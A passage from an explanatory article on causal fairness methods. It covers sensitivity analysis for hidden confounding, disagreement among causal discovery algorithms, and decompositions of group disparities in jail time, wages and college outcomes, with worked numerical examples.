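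The approach goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s. The analyst assumes a value for the hidden cause's strength and can then determine the remaining quantities from the data. The jail-time model instead tries to infer the hidden cause.

### A fair predictor built on the wrong graph

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied this idea to the law-school data. Their "Model A" is an analyst's guess at the graph. Race affects both earlier grades and exam scores, and grades affect exam scores. Each equation also has an error, the part of a student's result that the graph leaves unexplained, and the errors are independent. "Model B" has the same arrows but lets the errors correlate, as they would if an unrecorded cause, such as family support, raised both results. The test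 has five steps:

1. Fit Model A and calculate each student's errors.
2. Train a predictor of first-year grades on those errors alone. If Model A is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
3. Choose a correlation, fit Model B with it, and generate the grades and exam score each student would have had with a different race.
4. Use Model A's equations to calculate the errors for these hypothetical results, and feed them to the predictor.
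5. Average the squared difference between each student's actual and hypothetical predictions.

The average is zero if Model A is right. With two errors, the worst case within a given limit occurs when their correlation reaches the limit. With more errors, the worst case may occur elsewhere, because some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, if two errors are uncorrelated with each other, a third cannot have a correlation above 0.71 with both. Kilbertus and colleagues use an optimisation algorithm to search for the worst case.

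In the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones did. The researchers suspect that a slight misfit in the model caused the initial jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise. They found a similar pattern when they predicted health from job satisfaction, using a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service.

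In both tests, the predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one trained on every variable and one on every variable except race. But unfairness was measured differently for the ordinary predictors, as the average squared distance between their predictions and those of the fair predictor, so a predictor could score badly just by using more information.

This type of confounding can also be harmless. Suppose that belonging to a disadvantaged group lowers grades by 2 points and directly lowers exam scores by 1, and that each grade point adds 3 to the exam score. Moving a student into the disadvantaged group then changes the exam score by −1 − 3 × 2 = −7. Now suppose a hidden cause, unrelated to group, raises both grades and exam scores, so that a regression gives each grade point a weight of 4 instead of 3 and estimates the direct effect of group as +1 instead of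 −1. The total effect is still 1 − 4 × 2 = −7, so the hypothetical exam scores are correct and the predictor stays counterfactually fair.

In a linear model fitted without a penalty on large coefficients, these two mistakes cancel exactly at any correlation between −1 and 1. The unfairness in the experiments must therefore come from something else in the models, such as the penalty that Kilbertus and colleagues used. But the regression in the example still gives the direct effect the wrong sign. Hidden confounding can therefore make a claim about one pathway false even when a claim about all the pathways together remains true.

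### Limits on direct and indirect effects

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, consider hidden causes that are linked to group membership. They calculate upper and lower limits on the direct, indirect and spurious effects, given an assumed maximum strength Γ for the hidden confounding. When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. When Γ is 2 and there are two groups, learning the hidden cause for someone whose recorded confounders are already known could at most double or halve the odds that the person belongs to a given group.

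The limits on the effect move apart as Γ, the assumed strength of hidden confounding, grows. An analyst who does not know the true strength can raise Γ until the limits include zero. That value is the least confounding at which an apparently unfair effect could actually be zero. If the true strength is lower, the analyst still knows the direction of the effect.

Schröder and colleagues also train a predictor to keep the effects small even in the worst case. They tested it on simulated data in which a hidden cause distorted the direct effect:

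| Predictor | Limits on direct effect | Limits on indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Constrained, assuming no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constrained in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

These are averages over five training runs. For the predictor that assumed no hidden confounding, the limits on the direct effect had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, so the predictor may have been almost fair in some runs and much less fair in others.

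Schröder and colleagues then predicted sentence lengths for drug offenders in a national survey of US prisoners. The unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both groups. The constraint worked as intended, but this test cannot show that the new predictions are closer to the sentences an unbiased court would have given.

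### Did Black patients get less Paxlovid?

In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) examined whether COVID-19 patients who would die without the drug Paxlovid were equally likely to receive it whatever their race. Nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have died without the drug, so the researchers used records that predate it to estimate the risk of death without treatment. This assumes that the risk for similar patients stayed the same after the drug arrived, which is doubtful because the virus kept evolving and immunity grew.

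Sometimes this design gives useful limits without any assumption about the strength of hidden causes. In an example from the paper, 90 out of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would survive without treatment, so doctors treat between 40 and 50 of the 90, or 44% to 56%. But deaths from COVID-19 were so rare in the real data that the treated patients could have included all or none of those who would have died untreated.

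Byun and colleagues therefore limit how much the chance of treatment can differ between patients who have the same recorded characteristics but would have different outcomes without the drug. The chance for those who would survive, divided by the chance for those who would die, must lie between 1/γ and γ. When deaths are rare, the treatment rate among patients who would die is then roughly between the overall rate divided by γ and the overall rate multiplied by γ.

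For example, suppose doctors treat 10% of the first group and 13% of the second. With γ = 1.1, the limits are 9.1% to 11.0% for the first group and 11.8% to 14.3% for the second, so a gap remains. With γ = 1.2, the limits are 8.3% to 12.0% and 10.8% to 15.6%. These ranges overlap, so the two groups' true rates could be equal.

In the Paxlovid data, the rate for Black patients stayed below the rate for white patients up to γ = 1.11 and below the rate for Asian patients up to γ = 1.21. For comparison, Byun and colleagues measured how much diabetes, a known risk factor for severe COVID-19, changed a patient's chance of treatment, and got 1.09. A hidden cause only slightly stronger than diabetes could therefore overturn the finding about Black and white patients.

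To overturn the finding, the hidden cause would have to work in opposite directions in the two groups, so that the recorded data understate the treatment rate for Black patients who would die and overstate it for white patients who would die. The method allows for this because it calculates each group's limits separately. A hidden cause that worked the same way in both groups would leave most of the gap in place.

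### Wrong labels and missing people

Many common fairness measures do not estimate a causal effect, but they still depend on how the data arose. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) study three problems: errors in the recorded outcome, people missing from the data, and other policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank charges on a loan. The analyst draws a graph of how the problem arises and sets a limit on its size. A computer then searches for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit both the data and these assumptions. The method assumes that the analyst knows only each person's group, outcome and prediction, and that each of these has a limited number of values.

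The researchers trained a predictor on the Adult income data to have equal error rates across groups. If 5% of the outcomes were wrong and 5% of the population were missing, the gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible.

An invented example shows how a few wrong records can hide a large gap. Suppose women recorded as having high incomes make up 4% of a dataset, and a model identifies half of them. It also identifies half of the men with high incomes, so the measured gap is zero. If the recorded incomes of the women it identified are wrong, the model has missed every woman who really had a high income, and the true gap is 50 percentage points, even though only 2% of the records are wrong. The calculation gives the worst case, and real errors are unlikely to be concentrated among the women the model identified.

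In tests on 14 datasets, Fawkes and colleagues found that demographic parity, which uses only the predictions, was the least sensitive fairness measure. Measures that compare how often a given prediction turns out to be right were the most sensitive.

The assumptions behind a sensitivity analysis can also make a finding look safer than it is. In the COMPAS data, suppose that everyone the police rearrested had reoffended, that some reoffenders escaped arrest, and that within each racial group a reoffender's chance of arrest was unrelated to their score. The scores of the reoffenders the police caught would then be representative of all reoffenders in their group. ProPublica's figures for the share of reoffenders who had low scores, 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants, would be right however many crimes the police missed.

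Heavy policing probably raises both the chance of rearrest and the number of prior arrests, which raises risk scores. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can give "a false sense of security", and advise analysts to run the calculation with few assumptions before adding more.

### Three algorithms, three graphs

Analysts may also be unsure which arrows belong in the graph. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the arrows from data, mostly by testing which variables become independent once others are known. But different graphs can produce the same pattern of independence. If X and Z are independent once we know Y, the graph could be X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z or X ← Y → Z.

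Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three well-known algorithms on the same variables in the Adult data:

| Algorithm | Method | Pathways it found to income |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Removes links between variables that pass a test of independence | From sex, both directly and through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours |
| GES | Adds and then removes arrows to improve a score | From sex, directly; none from race |
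| FCI | Extends PC to allow for hidden common causes | From marital status only; sex and race unresolved |

An analyst who ran only GES would know that one algorithm found no pathway from race to income among the recorded variables. That result would not show that race has no effect on income, because the data leave out inherited wealth, discrimination and unequal access to education, any of which could be part of such a pathway.

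We cannot tell from real data which algorithm is right, so Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, simulated data with the Adult variables and a known graph. The graph had direct arrows from sex and race to income, 25 indirect pathways from sensitive characteristics, and a hidden cause that affected education, working hours and capital gains. PC and GES both missed the two direct arrows. Two other statistical methods found no valid pathway from the sensitive characteristics to income.

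Zanna and Sano's method, which combines statistics with questions to a large language model, found both direct arrows. Two other methods that use language models also found them but added a false arrow from age. The test may overstate how well these methods work. Language models already associate sex and race with income, and the researchers built those links into the simulation because they were considered plausible in earlier work. The test would be harder if some familiar links were absent from the true graph.

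### Averaging over many graphs

An auditor can calculate the result under many graphs instead of choosing one. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) resample the data, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and list every graph that fits the algorithm's output. Under each graph, they calculate how many people's predictions would change if their group changed. The spread of these results shows how much the audit depends on the graph.

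In a simulation with a group variable and two other characteristics, 100 resamples produced 327 graphs when the researchers supplied no background knowledge. When they specified that group membership comes before the other characteristics, the number fell to 109, and the average variance of a logistic regression's hypothetical scores fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006.

When the researchers instead assumed there was no arrow from group to one of the characteristics, the variance fell further, to 0.0001, but the measured unfairness fell too. A narrow range can therefore result from a strong assumption rather than strong evidence.

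Valério and colleagues report that their method found well-known biases in the COMPAS and Adult data with high confidence, even with little background knowledge. This may be compatible with the disagreement among the three algorithms, because they measure the effect of group membership through all pathways together. Graphs that disagree about the pathways can still agree about the total effect, as in the exam-score example. But their discovery algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that nothing about a person affects whether they appear in the data. The range of answers does not account for errors in those assumptions, and the COMPAS data include only people the police arrested.

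Zanna and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 on the same problem. Su and others study counterfactual fairness with imperfect graphs. Nagesh and others compare discovery algorithms in healthcare and find that the choice of graph can change an analysis of path-specific fairness.

### Causal Cards

Doubts about a graph can disappear when an analyst summarises the results for a manager or regulator. Zanna and colleagues propose a "Causal Card" to accompany each fairness claim. It records:

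- the decision and the exact claim
- the graph or graphs the analyst considered
- the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion
- whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives
- whether the claim is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved
- what the institution decided to do

In Zanna and colleagues' example card for the Adult data, the claim that sensitive characteristics have identifiable pathways to income is marked "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" because no pathway appears in all three graphs. The status applies to the claim, not the whole graph, because the same graph may support one claim well and another badly. An unresolved claim need not delay action, and they note that a risk of serious harm may justify precautions.

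The researchers have not tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards or make better decisions with them. They also give no general rule for which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include. An analyst who wants a "stable" result could leave out graphs that would undermine it, although critics could still challenge the list of graphs on the card.

### How strong is too strong?

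None of these methods can determine how strong a hidden cause is. Byun and colleagues say that γ is an assumption nobody can estimate from the data. Schröder and colleagues suggest asking experts how strong a hidden cause could be relative to a recorded one. This works best if researchers have recorded the most important causes. In the Broward County data, systemic disadvantage may matter more than any recorded variable, so a benchmark based on those variables could be too low.

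The numbers also can't be compared across methods. A correlation of 0.5, a Γ of 2 and a γ of 1.11 measure different things, so a finding that holds up to Γ = 2 is not necessarily more robust than one that holds up to γ = 1.11.

Even without a known strength, the calculation can be informative. The jail-time model of Islam and colleagues has no arrow from systemic disadvantage to the criminal record. In the invented jail-time example, 28% of group A and 40% of group B have a record, heavy disadvantage is 40 percentage points more common in group B, and a high risk of crime raises the chance of a record by 40 points. The inferred difference in risk depends on how strong the missing arrow is:

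| Effect of heavy disadvantage on the chance of a record | Extra share of group B at high risk |
|---|---|
| None | 30 percentage points |
| 15 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| 30 percentage points | 0 |

Leaving the arrow out of the graph amounts to choosing the top row of the table. If researchers showed the whole table, readers could see how much the conclusion about risk depends on that choice. Independent evidence about policing could help rule out some rows.

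A sensitivity analysis also can't show which pathways are fair. If slow courts explained all 1.5 months in the opening example, the claim that judges treat the groups differently would be wrong. The county would still have to decide whether group B's longer stays were an acceptable result of local backlogs or an injustice it should fix.

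## How can the effect of an intervention on a gap be estimated?

Suppose the county in the slow-courts example starts recording which court handles each case. It finds that a slow court adds five months to a person's jail time, and that slow courts handle 50% of group B's cases and 30% of group A's. If group B's share fell to 30%, its average jail time would fall by 5 × 0.2 = 1 month, and the gap would shrink from 1.5 months to 0.5. In *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) call this 1-month decrease the disparity reduction and the remaining 0.5 months the residual disparity.

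Neither figure is an effect of race, because group membership only determines whose averages the analyst compares. The answer would be the same whether group B's cases go to slow courts more often because of past segregation, present discrimination or chance. But the analyst has to account for anything that affects both the choice of court and jail time, such as the seriousness of the charge.

The calculation needs a record of the court, because without one the county would know neither the two shares nor the five months. An analyst could instead use an inferred cause, such as risk of crime, but the answer would then depend on every assumption behind the inference. Nobody could check whether a policy had made the groups equal, either.

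### Equal test scores and the wage gap

Jackson and VanderWeele applied the idea to a US survey of people who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. By 2006 or 2007, Black men's average hourly wage was 0.41 lower than white men's on a logarithmic scale, so a typical Black man earned about 34% less. They asked how much of this gap would remain if Black men had had the same distribution of scores as white men on a test of mathematics and verbal skills taken in their youth.

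Men from poorer families tended to have lower scores and might have earned less anyway, so the analysis has to separate the effect of scores from the effect of childhood circumstances (the mother's education, household income and poverty). Write x for childhood circumstances, m for the test score and Y for the outcome. If group B kept its own childhoods but had group A's scores, its average outcome would be

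μ = Σ E[Y | B, x, m] P(x | B) P(m | A)

where the sum covers every combination of x and m. The gap then splits in two:

- Disparity reduction: E[Y | B] − μ
- Residual disparity: μ − E[Y | A]

This requires that, among men of the same race, age and childhood circumstances, nothing else affects both test scores and wages. To estimate the result of equalising childhood circumstances, Jackson and VanderWeele similarly assume that, among men of the same race and age, nothing else affects both those circumstances and wages. Neither assumption is certain, since the analysis left out parents' occupations, for example.

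| Change | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal childhood circumstances | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Equal test scores | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Equal test scores among men with the same childhood circumstances | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% |

The last row shows what a conventional analysis of direct and indirect effects would give. Its 65% is a share of a smaller gap than the 66% above it, because the comparison has already removed the differences in childhood. Equalising scores only among men with similar childhoods would leave poor Black men with the low scores typical of poor white men.

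The estimate of 66% is imprecise. The residual of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the true residual could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.34. The estimate also depends on which aspect of education is equalised. When Jackson and VanderWeele equalised years of schooling instead of test scores, the wage gap fell by only 27%. A government can't set test scores directly, so it would need to find a programme that raises them, and that programme might also affect wages in other ways.

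In the same survey, the odds of having been incarcerated were 3.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and equal test scores would reduce that ratio to 1.9. This result is less secure than the one for wages. The formula for a yes-or-no outcome assumes that the outcome is rare, but 22% of the Black men had been incarcerated. The measure also counts sentences from before 1979, which the later test scores cannot have caused.

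### Four parts of a gap

Equalising a helpful programme can widen a gap if the programme doesn't help everyone. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (Yu and Elwert, 2024) shows why by splitting a gap into four parts.

Let D be 1 for people in the programme and 0 for everyone else. Write T₀ for a person's jail time without the programme and τ for the programme's effect on that person, so that T = T₀ + Dτ. A group's average is then

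E(T) = E(T₀) + E(D)E(τ) + Cov(D, τ)

The covariance is zero if places go to people at random. For a programme that shortens jail time, it is negative if places go to those who benefit most. Subtracting group A's average from group B's, and rearranging, gives:

- Baseline: E_B(T₀) − E_A(T₀)
- Prevalence: E_B(τ)[E_B(D) − E_A(D)]
- Effect: E_A(D)[E_B(τ) − E_A(τ)]
- Selection: Cov_B(D, τ) − Cov_A(D, τ)

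The baseline is the gap that would exist without the programme. The other parts of the gap arise because the groups take part at different rates, because the programme works better on average for one group, and because one group's places go to more suitable people.

In an invented example, people who finish a drug-treatment programme serve six months less than they otherwise would, but people who drop out serve four months more, because judges punish them for dropping out. In group A, 80% of people would finish, compared with only 20% in group B, where few can attend during working hours. A place in the programme would therefore reduce time served by an average of four months in group A and increase it by an average of two months in group B.

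Without the programme, jail time would average 10 months in group A and 12 in group B. At present, 60% of group A take part, chosen at random, and 20% of group B, chosen by staff who have picked exactly the people who will finish. The table changes this arrangement one step at a time:

| Step | Group A | Group B | Gap | Part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 7.6 | 10.8 | 3.2 | None |
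| Choose group B's 20% at random too | 7.6 | 12.4 | 4.8 | Selection (−1.6) |
| Raise group B's share to 60%, at random | 7.6 | 13.2 | 5.6 | Prevalence (−0.8) |
| Close the programme | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | Effect (3.6) |

Raising group B's participation to group A's level widens the gap by 0.8 months. An evaluation of group B's current participants would not predict this, because they all serve less time. But everyone in group B who would finish already has a place, so all the new participants would drop out. Even if the current participants kept their places, adding another 40% of the group would lengthen group B's average stay by 1.6 months.

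The effect on the gap also depends on whose participation changes. After the first change in the table, the county could instead cut group A's participation to 20%. This would shrink the gap from 4.8 months to 3.2, but only by making group A worse off, raising its average to 9.2 months.

Jackson and VanderWeele's calculation would compare the present arrangement directly with one in which 60% of group B are given places at random. It would correctly show that the gap grows by 2.4 months, but not that two-thirds of the growth comes from choosing participants at random. A county that knew the effect of random selection could keep its present method of selection and look for ways to help more of group B finish.

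### College degrees and family income

Yu and Elwert used the four parts to study how college affects the link between parents' and children's incomes. They followed 2,008 people from the 1979 survey, all of whom had finished high school. They compared people from the top and bottom 40% of families by income, and the outcome was each person's own income rank between ages 35 and 44. People from higher-income families ranked 21 percentiles higher on average. By age 29, 34% of them had graduated from college, compared with 9% of those from lower-income families.

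The table gives the parts in percentiles. A positive part widens the gap.

| Part | Estimate using neural networks | Range across four statistical models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.8 | 18.3 to 18.8 |
| Prevalence | 3.1 | 2.8 to 3.6 |
| Effect | 0.7 | −0.8 to 0.9 |
| Selection | −1.7 | −1.7 to −0.6 |

Nearly 90% of the income gap would remain if nobody went to college. The difference in graduation rates accounts for about 15% of the gap, and the average benefit of a degree did not differ detectably between the groups. Selection offsets about 7% of the gap, so choosing graduates at random within each group would widen it. The selection effect was statistically significant in three of the four models.

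Yu and Elwert suggest that lower-income students get a degree more for financial reasons, and higher-income students more to follow a social norm. The evidence for the claim about lower-income students is weak, because the estimate of selection in that group was not clearly different from zero in any of the models. Most of the selection part comes from the higher-income group, whose graduates gained less from a degree than randomly chosen members of the group would have.

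Most of the prevalence part reflects differences that existed before college. If graduation rates were made equal only among people with the same score on the test that Jackson and VanderWeele used, the gap would shrink by 3% to 6%.

These estimates assume that nothing unrecorded affects both graduation and income. A hidden cause as strong as a student's own expectation of getting a degree would account for only about 0.3 of the 3.1 percentiles due to prevalence. Its links with graduation and income would both have to be about three times as strong to account for all 3.1.

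The estimates also assume that one person's degree does not affect anyone else's outcome. This assumption cannot strictly hold for income ranks, because one person can rise only if someone else falls. A policy that nearly quadrupled the graduation rate of lower-income students might also change what a degree is worth.

### Why single changes need not add up

In Jackson and VanderWeele's results, equal childhood circumstances would remove 26% of the wage gap and equal test scores 66%. The sum is 92%, but making both equal would remove only 74%. The reason is that childhood circumstances affect wages partly through test scores, and each single change removes that pathway. The estimates imply the following split of the 0.41 gap:

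| Source of the gap | Size |
|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances, not through test scores | 0.03 |
| Childhood circumstances, through test scores | 0.08 |
| Test scores, not due to childhood circumstances | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.11 |

Equalising childhoods removes the first two rows, 0.11 in total, and equalising scores then removes another 0.19. If the analyst equalises scores first, that step removes 0.27, and equalising childhoods then removes only another 0.03. An advocate of anti-poverty programmes and an advocate of better schools could each choose the order that makes their own policy look more important.

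The effects of changing two causes separately can also add up to less than the effect of changing both together. Suppose an employer pays an extra €10 an hour to managers who work full time, and nothing extra to anyone else. Among men, 80% work full time and 50% are managers, compared with 40% and 20% among women. If working full time and being a manager are independent within each group, the bonus averages €4.00 for men and €0.80 for women. Giving women the men's rate of full-time work would remove €0.80 of the €3.20 gap, and giving them the men's rate of management jobs would remove €1.20. Making both changes would remove the full €3.20, although the separate effects add up to only €2.00.

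### The West German pay gap

*Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework* (Didden, 2024) compared changing one characteristic with changing several together, using survey data on 11,924 workers in the former West Germany in 2017. Women earned an average of €16.96 an hour and men €21.94, a gap of 22.7%. The ten characteristics studied included education, full-time work, work experience, industry and whether a person held a leading position.

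These characteristics affect one another in ways that are hard to specify, so Didden used a simulation that does not require their causal order:

1. Fit statistical models of the characteristics and of wages, allowing for interactions.
2. Give each person new values of the characteristics under study, drawn at random from the desired distribution. Draw the other characteristics from their usual distribution among people of the same sex who are similar in age, migration background and whether they live with children.
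3. Predict each person's wage from these values, and average the predictions.
4. Repeat the random draws 300 times and average the results.

In one set of simulations, women received the distribution found among men of the same age and education. In the other, women and men both received the distribution found in the whole sample. The wage changes below convert Didden's results from logarithms into approximate percentages of a typical hourly wage:

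| Who changes | What becomes equal | Reduction in gap | Women's wage | Men's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Work experience | 26.5% | +7% | No change |
| Women | Seven job characteristics and work experience | 71.2% | +20% | No change |
| Both | Full-time work | 29.8% | +1% | −7% |
| Both | All ten characteristics | 85.6% | +10% | −12% |

(The reductions refer to the gap in average log wages.)

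Among single changes, work experience narrowed the gap most when only women's characteristics changed, and full-time work narrowed it most when both groups' characteristics changed. But almost all of the narrowing from equal rates of full-time work would come from lowering men's pay, since men seem to lose more per hour than women when they work part time. Equalising work experience in both groups would narrow the gap less, by 21.5%, but mainly by raising women's pay. Someone who saw only the percentage reductions would probably choose the wrong policy. Equalising education in both groups would widen the gap, because women's pay would fall and men's would rise.

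The joint estimates assume that Didden recorded everything that affects both wages and the ten characteristics. Didden argues that unrecorded common causes of the characteristics, such as individual skills, should not bias the results. This is true only if skills have no separate effect on wages, which is unlikely. Random draws can also create implausible workers, such as a senior manager with hardly any experience. And if many more men worked part time, employers might stop treating it as a sign of low commitment, so the simulated 7% cut in men's pay might not happen.

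### Where should a limited intervention go?

A government often cannot equalise a cause for everyone, and must decide which places or institutions to help. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, call this problem impact remediation. It has three features:

- The groups differ in a desirable outcome, and the decision-maker considers the difference unfair.
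- An intervention can reduce the difference by improving the outcome for the disadvantaged group.
- The intervention reaches sets of people, such as everyone at a school, who may belong to several of the groups.

One of their examples is a hiring committee that receives too few applications from women and can set up booths at career fairs. It cannot send a booth to women as such, only to a fair that both women and men attend. To add some invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 potential applicants of each sex, and 100 women and 200 men currently apply. The committee can afford two of three booths:

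| Booth | Extra women | Extra men |
|---|---|---|
| Fair 1 | 40 | 100 |
| Fair 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Fair 3 | 40 | 10 |

Fairs 1 and 2 would bring in the most applicants, 220, including 100 women, but would widen the gap in application rates from 10 percentage points to 12. Fairs 2 and 3 would bring in 130 applicants, also including 100 women, and would narrow the gap to 3 points.

The effect of one booth may depend on where the others are. If 30 of the women whom fairs 2 and 3 would attract go to both, the two booths together add only 70 women and the gap narrows to 6 points. Bynum and colleagues therefore let the outcome at each place depend on the whole set of interventions. They look for the set that leaves the smallest measured disparity, and users can add limits on what happens within each group. Without such limits, an algorithm that only minimises the gap might make the better-off group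 worse off, as closing the drug-treatment programme would.

Bynum and colleagues use real data to work through a hypothetical decision about how to allocate funding to New York City's public schools. Matt Kusner and others had demonstrated an earlier method on the same problem. That method maximises the total benefit while limiting any benefit caused by a characteristic such as race, so it requires an estimate of what would have happened if people's race had been different. Bynum and colleagues treat race as a way of dividing up students and not as a cause, so they need to estimate only the effect of funding on each group.

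This avoids only part of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to causal graphs of race. Bynum and colleagues accept that if two variables in a graph both help to define a social category, a causal arrow between them may make no sense, and that their method cannot be used with such a graph.

### An order of work

A county that wanted to reduce a gap in jail time could combine these methods in the following order:

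1. **Name the outcome and the measure.** "Average days in jail before trial, as a difference between groups" is specific enough to test. "Disparity in sentencing" is not.
2. **Choose recorded causes that a policy could change.** For each one, specify whose values would change and to what level.
3. **Check that the data allow the comparison.** If nobody in group B with a serious charge went to a fast court, the records cannot show how long such a person would have stayed in jail.
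4. **Estimate each change alone and then together.** If the policies would start at different times, estimate them in that order as well.
5. **Report each group's average before and after, with its uncertainty.** Readers can then see whether the gap narrows because one group gains or because the other loses.
6. **Recalculate the result with a plausible omitted cause.** In the slow-courts example, suppose the county has not recorded serious charges, which add six months to jail time and are 50 percentage points more common in slow courts. Three of the five months would then be due to the charges, and equalising the courts would narrow the gap by 0.4 months instead of one.
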